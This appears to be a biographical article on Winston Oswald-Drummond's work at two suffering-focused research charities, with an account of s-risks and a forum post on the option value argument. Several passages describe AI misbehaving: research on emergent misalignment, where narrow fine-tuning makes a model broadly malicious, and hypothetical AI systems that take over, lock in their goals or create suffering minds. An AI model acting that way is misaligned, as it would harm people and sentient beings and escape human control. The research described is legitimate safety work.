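# Winston Oswald-Drummond: his career at the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk

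## What are s-risks, and which organisations work to reduce them?

Winston Oswald-Drummond has worked in a small field devoted to preventing futures that contain vast amounts of suffering. He has worked for the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and, later, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which hired him as a community manager.

CRS and CLR both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Effective altruists who worry about the far future have mostly worried about human extinction, but people at CRS and CLR worry more about terrible futures in which civilisation survives.

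Many of them hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, which the Center for Reducing Suffering defines as a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that these views vary in strength. The milder ones permit an act that adds to the world's suffering only if it also produces a much larger amount of good. Under negative utilitarianism, which is stricter, an act that adds no intense suffering is always better than one that does, whatever else the second act achieves. A related view, the Asymmetry, concerns only the creation of new lives and holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

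An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute (CLR's earlier name), defined this as severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". He based this on how many individuals a disaster affects and how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is very bad for the victim but affects few people. Factory farming is worse on both measures, since it affects billions of animals and the life of a battery hen is arguably worse than no life at all. An s-risk is about as severe as factory farming but affects far more individuals.

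Sentient software is the field's usual example. Engineers might learn to build digital minds that can feel, and run them in enormous numbers. Daniel points out that the first such minds might be unable to use written language, and so unable to report distress. Their makers could cause them to suffer without noticing. An AI system with an unrelated goal might do similar harm, also without cruelty, by running worker programs in which pain guides behaviour, much as pain teaches a person not to touch a hot plate. Philosophers dispute whether software could suffer, though Daniel holds that most current theories of mind allow it in principle.

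Other s-risks do not require digital minds. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of CRS, sorts s-risks by cause. Agential s-risks come from actors who inflict suffering on purpose, out of hatred or as a tactic in a conflict. Incidental s-risks are side effects, such as the suffering of the digital workers above or of animals farmed across many planets. Natural s-risks involve no agent, and the standard example is wild animal suffering on a cosmic scale.

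Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is separate from s-risks. Humanity could survive and build something dreadful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argued that people overlook this possibility when they frame the future, as they usually do, as a choice between extinction and utopia. S-risks could also remain after human extinction, if the AI system that killed everyone went on to create suffering minds.

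The difference affects what people should work on. Disaster shelters make extinction less likely but do little to change how the future goes if humans survive. In Daniel's toy example, a guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years would prevent long-lasting s-risks but hardly help against extinction. Some measures may reduce one danger while increasing the other, which is partly why Knutsson considers the two together in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025).

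### The argument over priority

According to DiGiovanni, the case for prioritising s-risks rests on three premises. The first is that people should try to influence the long-term future, because most of the beings who will ever matter will live then and because influencing it is feasible. The second is that reducing intense suffering is among the top moral priorities. The third is that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes, since some futures could be far worse than the typical one.

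A person can accept the second premise without holding a suffering-focused view. Moral theories disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all of them count severe suffering as bad, so preventing it is a fairly safe choice for someone unsure which theory is right. But the same uncertainty also supports the option value argument, which holds that humanity should instead first ensure its survival so that later generations can decide with more knowledge. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, could also prioritise a flourishing future if s-risks were improbable enough.

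In *S-risks*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours distinguishes two senses of the term. If it covers any future with more suffering than Earth has seen so far, s-risks are quite likely, simply because there may be so many more individuals. If it means outcomes worse than extinction, 80,000 Hours guesses that they are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that the likelihood is hard to know because so few people have studied the question.

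*Non-Negligible*, a February 2026 essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, responds to the suspicion that s-risks are a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff leads a person to make an absurd choice. Its main reply is that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, and avoiding an s-risk means avoiding all of them. As an invented example, ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). The real routes are probably less independent, because technology and population growth contribute to many of them, and shared causes lower the combined chance. The essay's second argument, which seems stronger, is that cruelty, indifference and bad incentives have already caused mass suffering in war and factory farming, and an s-risk would need only the same mechanisms at a larger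 scale.

These points are a decent answer to anyone who calls s-risks negligible, but they don't address how likely s-risks are compared with extinction. Daniel did make that comparison, arguing that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because both worries assume the same technologies. DiGiovanni, writing later on CLR's site, concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. He argues instead that so few people work on s-risks that the best opportunities may still be open, and that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than securing a utopia.

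The other half of the objection is that nobody can tell what will reduce s-risks centuries from now. Philosophers call this cluelessness. A well-meant action today has consequences that nobody can fully trace, and some of them may make things worse. DiGiovanni replies that a person need not trace them all. The world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time. One example is value lock-in, in which one set of values permanently controls the future, as could happen if one AI system defeated its rivals and fixed its own goals for good. If some lasting states are more prone to s-risks than others, it is enough to influence which one comes about in the near future. A second strategy is to leave later generations better placed to act, since they will know more.

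The reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to work out which lasting states are dangerous, and DiGiovanni grants that this may be very hard. CRS warns that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more harm than they prevent, and CLR has studied when the interventions it favours might backfire.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded CRS in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry. Baumann had been a quantitative trader and had researched cooperative AI at University College London. Vinding studied mathematics in Copenhagen and published *Suffering-Focused Ethics* in 2020. Baumann published *Avoiding the Worst*, a general introduction to s-risks, in 2022.

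The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) starts from the view, stated in its *About us*, that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it and whenever it happens. Its concern therefore extends to wild animals, invertebrates and any artificial beings that turn out to be sentient. It focuses on s-risks because it expects the vast majority of sentient beings to live in the long-term future. Its research combines moral philosophy with the practical question of how to reduce the most suffering with limited resources. CRS has deliberately kept that question open. It cites psychological research in which people considering two hypotheses tended to reason as if only the more likely one existed, and it fears that a research group could settle on a single favourite scenario in the same way.

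The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has always had a small budget. In a fundraising post, CRS put its usual annual budget at around $125,000 and said it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). When a reader asked how seven people could live on that, one of the founders replied that many worked part-time, that together they filled the equivalent of about five full-time posts, and that he needed no regular salary. All the money came from individual donors (Center for Reducing Suffering, *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, 2025).

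By late 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) described itself as a think tank of about three full-time posts, and it was turning towards policy. It plans to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange (SAGE), in January 2027. It is also trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers to look for ways to reduce s-risks through AI or space governance. CRS explained its reasoning for the AI work in *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, published in July 2026. People usually propose AI rules with national security, cyberattacks or human survival in mind, and CRS examines whether such proposals are also good for reducing suffering.

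### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR is the older group. Volunteers started it in July 2013, and it spent nothing in its first year and $28,422 in its second, according to its *Transparency* page. It developed as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) uses a little softer ethical language than CRS. In *About us*, CLR gives priority to reducing involuntary suffering and holds that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, but it places these views within "commonsensical value pluralism". CLR also has a much narrower focus than CRS, working on the worst risks from advanced AI, above all harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

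The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes two lines of research. One is experimental and concerns the personas of language models, meaning the characters they take on. CLR researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, which found that fine-tuning a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it malicious much more generally. They also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a habit. The team has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. This work bears fairly directly on s-risks, because a powerful system with a spiteful character is the kind of agent that an agential s-risk requires.

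The other line of work is conceptual and concerns safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave each of them at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AI systems might agree beforehand that if talks fail, they will settle the matter by a harmless substitute for a fight and honour the result. CLR wants AI companies to make such arrangements more likely, and has begun testing whether current models would unwisely make commitments that rule them out. According to the update, very few people are available for this work.

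CLR also makes grants through its CLR Fund and does community building, which means recruiting, teaching and connecting people who may work on a cause. In a fundraising post about its plans for 2023, CLR reported calls or meetings with more than 150 people interested in reducing s-risks, as well as fellowships and a retreat. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that staff departures in 2024 and 2025 forced it to limit community building to the essentials. This work has since recovered somewhat. Eight summer research fellows started in June 2026, a four-week online course on safe Pareto improvements was due to run in August, and CLR again has a research community manager.

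### How a very small field divides its work

The two groups have overlapping aims and share some people. Baumann sits on CLR's board of trustees, and the essayist Brian Tomasik advises both. CRS covers more topics, including moral philosophy, animals and space, and mostly produces books and essays. CLR studies AI in more depth and runs experiments on models. CLR is also bigger. Its *Team* page listed nine staff and four research affiliates in November 2026, and the $400,000 it set out to raise for 2026 was twice the minimum CRS expected to need for the whole year. CLR has both institutional and individual funders. CRS's new interest in AI governance brings its work closer to CLR's, though CRS approaches AI through policy rather than experiments.

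80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. In a field that small, it is hard to maintain a strict division of labour. When CRS advertised for staff in June 2021, a single notice covered operations, growth and research. Tristan Cook, who now runs CLR, did research there before leading its community building, while James Faville moved from community building to research. According to the CRS *Team* page, Zoé Roy-Stang handles both operations and teaching programmes there.

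80,000 Hours advises people to gain a good understanding of s-risks before they try to achieve anything substantial, because the subject is so uncertain and efforts could easily go wrong. Anyone who runs a course or a career call therefore has to know the arguments and their weak points. The courses are also a way to recruit. CLR hired one of its empirical researchers, Daniel Tan, from the 2025 summer fellowship, and it treats the course on safe Pareto improvements as a trial for people it may later employ.

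## What is known about his career, role by role?

Oswald-Drummond first worked for CRS, where he did research, operations and outreach. He joined CLR as Community Manager in late 2023 and was probably still there in spring 2024. By November 2026 CLR no longer listed him among its staff. Neither organisation has published his exact start or end dates, so most dates here are ranges worked out from annual reviews, charity accounts and staff pages.

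The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Year in Review 2022* introduces Oswald-Drummond as a member of its team. Jesse Clifton, then executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), announced in a review of 2023 that Oswald-Drummond had joined CLR. An earlier version of CLR's team page described his duties. CLR's web page for its introductory course, *S-risk Introductory Fellowship*, gave his work email address for questions about the course.

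| Date the evidence speaks for | What it shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | On CRS's team of five, in research, operations and outreach | Center for Reducing Suffering, annual review |
| Late 2023 | Has "just started" as CLR's Community Manager | Clifton |
| Between late 2023 and June 2024 | Runs CLR's introductory fellowship, gives talks, hosts meetups | Center on Long-Term Risk, old team page |
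| May 2024 | Contact for CLR's introductory fellowship | Center on Long-Term Risk, fellowship page |
| July 2026 | Not on CRS's team page | Center for Reducing Suffering, team page |
| November 2026 | Not on CLR's team page | Center on Long-Term Risk, current team page |

One archived copy of CLR's old team page, saved in November 2025, lists Oswald-Drummond but describes the team as it stood at some point between late 2023 and the middle of 2024. It still lists Clifton as executive director and Amrit Sidhu-Brar as director of operations, although Sidhu-Brar gave up that post in June 2024 and Clifton stepped down in January 2025. The copy is therefore not evidence that Oswald-Drummond was working at CLR in November 2025.

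### Research, operations and outreach at CRS

CRS's 2022 team had five people. CRS labelled Magnus Vinding, Tobias Baumann and Teo Ajantaival "Writer/Research", and Brian Tomasik was an adviser. Oswald-Drummond's label combined research with operations and outreach, and nobody else's label included either of the last two. CLR later described his time at CRS in much the same way, but called the outreach "community building".

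He seems to have been at CRS for at least a year by then, because its team page already listed him in late December 2021. CRS started in 2020, so he joined within its first two years.

CRS was a very small operation. It began 2022 with £1,387.54 and received £171,067.35 in donations that year. It spent £101,865.98 on salaries, work trials, bank fees, and the website and administration. The remaining £70,588.91 carried over into 2023. Even if all the spending had gone to the four people other than Tomasik, they would have received an average of about £25,500 each.

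CRS counted two books among its achievements that year. Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* is about which policies would do most to relieve severe suffering, and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* is the introduction to s-risks mentioned earlier. CRS also highlighted six shorter pieces, including career advice for people who want to reduce suffering and an argument that animal advocates should include insects. It did not credit Oswald-Drummond with any of this work. His label shows that he did research, but not what he researched. The main public evidence of his thinking is a forum post that appears to be his.

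For 2023, CRS planned a newsletter, audio and video material, more social media activity and registration as a charity. It wanted to hire a communications manager and raise $100,000, and it expected a budget similar to the previous year's. Most of these plans concern outreach, which was part of his job, but CRS did not assign them to anyone by name.

A year later the Center for Reducing Suffering (2023) reported that it had launched the newsletter and built a "Start Here" page for newcomers. People from CRS had also attended effective altruism conferences in London, in Boston and online. He may have been among them, but this is unconfirmed because CRS did not name them. At the time, its reserves would have lasted about nine months.

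When he left CRS is less clear than when he joined CLR. CLR's old team page lists CRS as a previous job, so he had left by June 2024 at the latest. The simplest reading is that he moved directly from CRS to CLR in late 2023, but a gap between the jobs or a short overlap would also fit the evidence.

### Community Manager at CLR

Clifton explained that CLR needed Oswald-Drummond because its community-building staff had left during 2023 and uncertainty about funding had kept it from replacing them immediately. CLR still offered career calls and ran a summer research fellowship for ten people, but Clifton said progress was slow. The trustees wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) that a new Community Manager was hired in "late 2023" to lead community building. They did not name the manager, but Clifton identified him as Oswald-Drummond.

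Oswald-Drummond moved to a much larger organisation. CLR spent just under £2 million on its charitable work in 2023, roughly twenty times what CRS had spent in 2022.

*Open Position*, an earlier job advertisement from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives a fair idea of what a Community Manager did there. The deadline was in October 2022. CLR sought a third full member for its community-building team, under the director of operations, Stefan Torges, at a salary of £60,000. It thought the job would suit somebody with up to four years' experience in similar work, and it required no particular qualification. The new manager might run introductory fellowships, advise students and professionals by phone, represent CLR at conferences and host regular events in London. A suitable person could also take on a retreat for 30 to 50 people, the summer fellowship, or applications to CLR's grant fund.

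The selection process for that post was slow and fairly demanding, with an application form, a paid written test of up to four hours, interviews, and then a paid work trial of one to ten days. CLR also wanted candidates who could engage with AI safety research, because it believed that nobody can build a community around a subject without understanding parts of it.

CLR hired Oswald-Drummond about a year after that deadline, so his terms and the selection process may have been different. The position had changed by then. Torges had left the staff in June 2023, and the new manager was to lead the work rather than join two colleagues already doing it. The old team page lists nobody else with a community-building title.

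Clifton set the broad first task of finding the main bottlenecks to good work on s-risks and devising a strategy to address them. One reader of the review doubted that a shortage of talent could be the bottleneck, since entry-level programmes seemed to attract plenty of good candidates. CLR replied that talent and money were both important constraints. This rather general answer doesn't rule out that the field had enough beginners but too few people ready for senior posts, or too few posts for either group.

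The trustees had more concrete plans for 2024, which included a refreshed community-building strategy, another summer fellowship, at least one introductory fellowship, more coaching calls, and talks and workshops at conferences. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), they reported that both fellowships had gone ahead. The summer fellowship had ten fellows, who each spent two months on a research project under a mentor. CLR had also held coaching and advising calls and invited several people to its offices. The trustees did not report any conference talks or workshops, or say whether the strategy had been refreshed.

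Oswald-Drummond should not be credited with everything on that list, because CLR named only three parts of his work on its team page: running the introductory fellowship, giving talks and hosting meetups. Neither CLR nor CRS gave a title, date or place for any of the talks, so their subjects are unknown.

### How the introductory fellowship worked

The S-risk Intro Fellowship is the best-documented part of his job. Despite the name, it was a part-time online course, not a paid research post. CLR first ran it in February and March 2023, some months before he arrived, with 24 participants. The second run, in January and February 2024, had 23 participants and is the only one within the period when he is on record as working at CLR.

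The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described the course's format in *2024 S-risk Intro Fellowship* (2023). The course lasted six weeks and took three to five hours a week. Participants read background material on each week's topic in their own time, then discussed it in small groups with CLR staff in a one-hour video meeting. CLR researchers joined the meetings related to their own work. In the last week, each group chose its topic from a list. Participants also heard talks by s-risk researchers and could book a personal career call.

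Applicants filled in a form by 7 December 2023. CLR interviewed some of them for 10 to 15 minutes and aimed to decide by 21 December. The course was for effective altruists who were at least seriously considering making s-risks their career priority, and who had spent less than ten hours talking with CLR's staff. These criteria were not strict. CLR's annual report gives the number of participants but not the number of applicants, so we can't tell how selective the course was.

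CLR told applicants that the course would help them prepare for its summer research fellowship, and the career calls gave staff a chance to get to know them individually. Oswald-Drummond probably took over a course that was already largely designed, because applications for its second run opened at about the time he started.

The curriculum focused on the two sources of s-risk that CLR considered most important. One was conflict involving transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to change society profoundly. The other was malevolent actors, meaning people who might use great power to deliberately cause suffering.

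A commenter on the announcement questioned that choice. Other writers had argued that two other kinds of s-risk from advanced AI were the most likely. One was the "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system human values but get some detail disastrously wrong. The other was an AI system with unrelated goals that causes suffering as a means to them. On that view, malevolent actors were less of a concern, though the commenter acknowledged that AI conflict might belong in the second category. CLR replied that its current best guess was that near misses were significantly less likely than other s-risks of comparable scale, and referred the commenter to a longer article.

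The disagreement is about probabilities that nobody can measure, and CLR openly relied on a guess. Participants spent most of the six weeks on one organisation's ranking of the dangers. That is reasonable for a course meant to prepare people to work with CLR, but less so for a general introduction to the field.

CLR soon changed the format. *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* (Faville, 2024) opened applications on 19 November 2024 for a two-part successor. The Foundations Course would introduce CLR's research, and the seminars would cover particular causes in more depth for people who had finished the course or already knew the material. By January 2026 CLR was offering the introductory part under a third name. The topics in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the CLR Fundamentals Program* were broader and closer to CLR's newer research, and included the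 personas of language models, safe Pareto improvements, AI governance and epistemology, alongside malevolent or fanatical actors.

### A second fellowship with almost the same name

CLR credited Oswald-Drummond with running its own S-risk course. CRS launched a separate S-risk Introductory Fellowship in June 2024, after he had moved to CLR, and neither organisation has connected him with it.

In *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship*, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) promised a broader curriculum than that of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CRS wanted applicants who were committed to reducing suffering effectively, were interested in moral philosophy and already knew the main ideas of effective altruism. CLR's criteria focused more on career plans. The difference matches the wider scope of CRS's work.

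The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) scheduled a second run of its fellowship, again online and six weeks long, for February 2026. Zoé Roy-Stang works on the programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has recommended that people interested in its Fundamentals Program also consider the CRS fellowship.

### When did he leave CLR?

The latest firm evidence that he was at CLR is the fellowship page that lists his email address. The page gives the last quarter of 2024 as the expected opening of the next applications, so it was written before then, and an archived copy dates from 9 May 2024. The course it describes had ended only a couple of months earlier, which makes it less likely that his address was left up after he had gone.

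Community building at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) shrank towards the end of that year. CLR attributed this to changes in leadership and strategy and to "temporary contracts ending". It did not say whose contracts those were, and there is no evidence about the terms on which he worked, so it is not known whether his was one of them.

Other people were doing parts of the job by then. James Faville announced the new course in November 2024. Tristan Cook, listed as a researcher on CLR's old team page, led the community-building team before he became managing director in early 2025. Oswald-Drummond may have worked under Cook for some time, or may already have left when Cook took over.

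In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) kept only the summer fellowship, career calls and another run of the Foundations Course as community activities. At the end of that year, after the staff departures mentioned earlier, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) announced a plan to hire a Community Coordinator in 2026 to lead community building. CLR would hardly need one if a Community Manager were still in charge of this work, so Oswald-Drummond had probably left the role by December 2025. In November 2026, CLR's staff included Santeri Tani as research community manager, and Oswald-Drummond was not among its employees, affiliates, trustees or advisers.

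The safe range for his departure is therefore May 2024 to November 2026. He is much more likely to have left in the first half of that range. The cuts of late 2024 make that autumn or winter plausible, but only plausible.

He does not appear to have returned to the Center for Reducing Suffering. Its team page did not list him in a version archived in November 2025 or in the July 2026 version. The November page listed Alistair Webster as managing communications. Neither organisation has said what Oswald-Drummond did next.

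### Education and route into the field

No reliable public source describes his education or how he became involved in effective altruism. CLR's old team page mentioned degrees or universities for most of his colleagues, but for him it mentioned only his previous job at CRS.

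## What does the forum post attributed to him argue about human survival and the worst futures?

On 24 October 2023, a user called Winston published a short post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. The attribution to Oswald-Drummond is based on the matching first name and the post's subject.

The post's topic and timing both fit him well, since few people work on s-risks and it appeared at about the time he joined CLR. Its author thanks David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who have both written about s-risks. The post is probably his, but this is unconfirmed.

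### The option value argument and the reply

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. The option value argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that preventing extinction is worthwhile because they doubt that humanity's future will be good on balance. According to the argument, even these pessimists should want humanity to survive for now, because extinction is permanent, whereas a surviving civilisation can learn more about ethics and its own prospects, and can still end itself if the future looks bad enough.

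The post argues that this reasoning fails in the futures that matter most. The inhabitants of a terrible future would need enough control over events to end it deliberately, including the ability to coordinate with one another. They would also need the motivation, which means caring about everyone's suffering and thinking carefully about what to do. A world where people had both would probably not have become terrible. As the author puts it, "If they did, why would these worlds be so dystopian?"

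A lack of either will or coordination is enough to remove the option of stopping the suffering. A cruel dictator might be able to stop it but not want to. Rival powers might all prefer to stop, but none would dare to go first. The post concludes that people today can't rely on later generations to prevent s-risks, and that some resources should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance.

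The post recommends putting some effort into improving the future on the assumption that humanity survives, and it explicitly does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. A person could accept this modest conclusion while still spending most of their time on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the inhabitants of a bad future can end it. In it, humanity has a 60 per cent chance of a good future, worth +10; a 10 per cent chance of a bad future run by reflective people who could end it, worth −10; and a 30 per cent chance of a far worse future that nobody controls, worth −30. Extinction counts as 0, and so does any future that its inhabitants end promptly.

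| Which bad futures can people end? | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 1 − 9 | −4 |
| All of them | 6 | +6 |
| Only the reflective one | 6 − 9 | −3 |

The option to end bad futures would be worth 10 if people could end all of them, enough to turn a bad bet into a good one, but it would be worth 1 if they could end only the reflective future.

More generally, the option's value is the sum of *p* × *q* × *h* over all bad futures, where *p* is the probability of a given future, *q* is the chance that its inhabitants would end it, and *h* is how far its value is below zero. The post's central claim is that *q* tends to be lowest where *h* is highest.

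That claim holds only if *q* is very low. If people in the uncontrolled future had even a 10 per cent chance of ending it, the option would gain another 0.9 and nearly double in value. A one-in-three chance would raise the expected value of survival to zero. The author gives good reasons to think that escape from the worst futures is unlikely, but doesn't estimate how unlikely.

With the numbers in the last row, extinction would score better than survival, but only because of the invented probabilities. Making them somewhat more hopeful, by moving ten percentage points from the uncontrolled future to the good one, raises the total from −3 to +1 and reverses the result. That gain is four times the gain from the limited exit, which illustrates why the author would rather improve the future than count on an exit from it. The example can't show how hard such an improvement would be to achieve.

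### The sources behind the post

The argument was not new, and the author didn't present it as new. Most of the post consists of long quotations from earlier writers.

One is from *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. They considered a milder form of the option, in which later generations decide whether to colonise space. Those generations would need better values and more knowledge to decide better than people could today, but people that wise would probably colonise space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and these agents would decide worse than people today.

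Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that the option value argument was a weak reason to reduce extinction risk, but they still favoured doing so because they found other reasons sufficient. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a reply to them, disputes their conclusion and argues that reducing extinction risk could do more harm than good in expectation. It also argues that much depends on how humanity dies out, since a disaster that killed only humans would leave a very different world from one that killed all life on Earth.

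Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* responded to a more specific claim, made by some effective altruists, that even a small credence in "upside-focused" views, perhaps 1 to 20 per cent, was enough to make extinction risk a top priority. On these views, creating a great deal of happiness or other value matters very much. They argued that if humanity survived and careful reflection favoured the opposite, "downside-focused" kind of view, such as suffering-focused ethics, later generations could simply act on it.

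Gloor replied that under this plan, people would act on a downside-focused view only in a future run by careful altruists, where it is least needed. Gloor was more worried that events would pass a point of no return before compassionate people gained control.

Even so, Gloor thought that option value increased the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain after long reflection, and wise survivors could reduce it. They might also discover something that fundamentally changes the assessment, for example in the ethics of infinite worlds. Finally, Gloor argued that if many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future is probably also better by the standards of those views than it looks under today's uncertainty. Gloor concluded that option value isn't decisive for somebody with only a slight credence in upside-focused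 views, but becomes highly relevant as that credence grows.

This gives the option value argument more weight than the post's own summary does. It seems the better position, because the limited exit in the worked example still has a positive value of 1.

DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks attributes the option value argument to the philosopher William MacAskill. DiGiovanni added that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their settlements could make it very hard to coordinate on anything, including preventing s-risks. Since AI systems that disempowered humans might also cause s-risks, DiGiovanni concluded only that option value does "not necessarily" favour work on extinction risks from AI.

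### What readers objected to

Most of the early replies were friendly, and several argued that the post did not go far enough. One commenter doubted that even a careful, reflective humanity would be safe. Humans might accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders and dissenters, or value free will above preventing harm. The commenter compared such reflection to that of an AI system built to fill the universe with paperclips, which pauses to consider whether they should be green or blue. On this view, option value is most convincing when the person keeping the option open is also the person who will use it, and humanity as a whole may choose quite differently from that person.

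The author had partly anticipated this in a footnote, doubting that humans would reflect and coordinate well even in futures that go fairly well, but adding that the main argument doesn't depend on this doubt. That is correct, because the argument needs only the worst futures to lack an exit. But if the commenter is right, the reflective future in the worked example has no exit either, and the option is worth nothing.

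It is hard to tell how common such values are. Wei Dai, who often writes on the forum about AI and philosophy, discussed a survey in which a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal, unbearable pain. Results in three other countries were similar. Dai found this so strange that he suspected careless answers or a data mix-up, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would endorse after thinking carefully.

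Another commenter criticized the "long reflection", the proposal that humanity should make itself safe and then deliberate for a long time before doing anything irreversible. This would require strong limits on what people could do, and the commenter doubted that anyone could impose them. Even if someone did, people might fail to agree, or malevolent actors might take over the process. Survival also keeps open the option of losing control, which the commenter called "option disvalue".

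Siebe Rozendal had made much the same argument in a 2019 master's thesis, and quoted the thesis in a reply to the post. Rozendal allowed for a small amount of option value in fringe cases, where a wise and powerful civilisation finds that its future is bad and that it has no way to improve it except by ending itself. But somebody might also use that option to end a civilisation that was going very well. In the worked example, a one-in-six chance of losing the good future this way would reduce the expected value by 1, cancelling the entire benefit of the exit.

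The author changed the post in response to a reader's objection to its wording. An earlier version used "existential risk" to cover both human extinction and undesirable lock-ins that fall short of an s-risk. The reader objected to grouping the two in this argument, because preventing extinction is bad if the future is bad on balance, while preventing an undesirable lock-in seems good either way.

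The author agreed that the post was really about extinction but disputed the reader's last point, since an undesirable lock-in might prevent something even worse. The author had used the broader term to answer a variant of the option value argument, which holds that people need only avoid bad lock-ins for now and can then coordinate to prevent s-risks later. The author promised to edit the post, and it now refers to extinction risk.

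Dai objected to the title and suggested something like "The option value argument for preventing extinction doesn't work". He feared that readers would remember the post as an attack on option value in general. He also worried that they might come to see preventing extinction as the standard way to increase option value, and use "the option value argument" to mean only that case, even where the context didn't make this clear. The author does not appear to have replied, and the title stayed the same.

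Dai's objection is a good one. People who work on s-risks also try to keep options open, for example by helping later generations become wiser and better able to act. The post gives no reason to think this is futile. It shows only that survival alone doesn't guarantee the wisdom or control those generations would need.

### The user's comments on AI and value lock-in

The same user's other forum comments about AI help explain why the post is so pessimistic about who might control the future. Another user had suggested that a very capable AI system would develop suitably nuanced values. Winston replied by citing the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent could have almost any values, however intelligent it is. Winston also argued that even if there are objective moral truths, a system could discover them and not care, and that it could know its values were crude by human standards without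 being wrong about any facts.

This shows what is possible, not what is likely. Winston accepted that intelligence and good values might be correlated in practice. He thought that if the current path led to AI systems with humane values, this could still be a value lock-in, though one the other user would not consider bad. He also expected people to disagree about values even with perfect information, and doubted that anyone could give AI systems values that would make everyone happy.

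He was not sure that AI would lead to a lock-in at all, because powerful systems might be so widely distributed that none of them could take over everything.

If power is widely spread, no single bad set of values is likely to control the future permanently. But many independent AI systems with different goals might also find it hard to agree to stop something terrible, and the post treats a failure to coordinate as one of the main reasons why no one would have the option to shut things down.

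### Later debate about survival and better futures

In March 2024 the post appeared in a reading list on the long reflection and in a collection of 2023 posts that readers considered valuable and underrated. A year later the organisers of the Existential Choices Debate Week linked to it in their announcement. From 17 to 23 March 2025, forum users debated whether to put more work into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen were among five invited guests who discussed the question with them.

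AI made the two sides harder to separate. One participant thought that most AI catastrophes would not kill everyone. Many of those that did would not have counted as extinction under the debate's rules, because an AI civilisation that began on Earth would carry on. He therefore regarded most work on AI risk as a way to improve the future. The post has the same difficulty because it treats preventing extinction and preventing s-risks as different tasks. They are clearly different when the threat is an asteroid, but much less so when it is an AI system that would replace humanity and determine what happens next. Gloor had been careful to limit part of his argument to extinction risks that don't come from AI.

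In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also argued for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing near-term catastrophes. However, he was mainly interested in turning good futures into great ones, while the post is about avoiding the worst futures. According to a passage that Dai quoted on the forum, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1 per cent of what it could be, and later raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent.

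Forethought's *Against Maxipok* criticised the principle that people who want to help the long-term future should concentrate on reducing existential risk. It argued that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can still influence what gets locked in. In one of its examples, governments that fear terrorists will use biological weapons to wipe out humanity could form a world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make authoritarian rule permanent. Assuming that extinction has zero value and the future would otherwise be good, this would do more harm than good if authoritarian rule removed more than 1 per cent of the future's value. The example supports the post's view that survival is not enough, without relying on a suffering-focused ethic.

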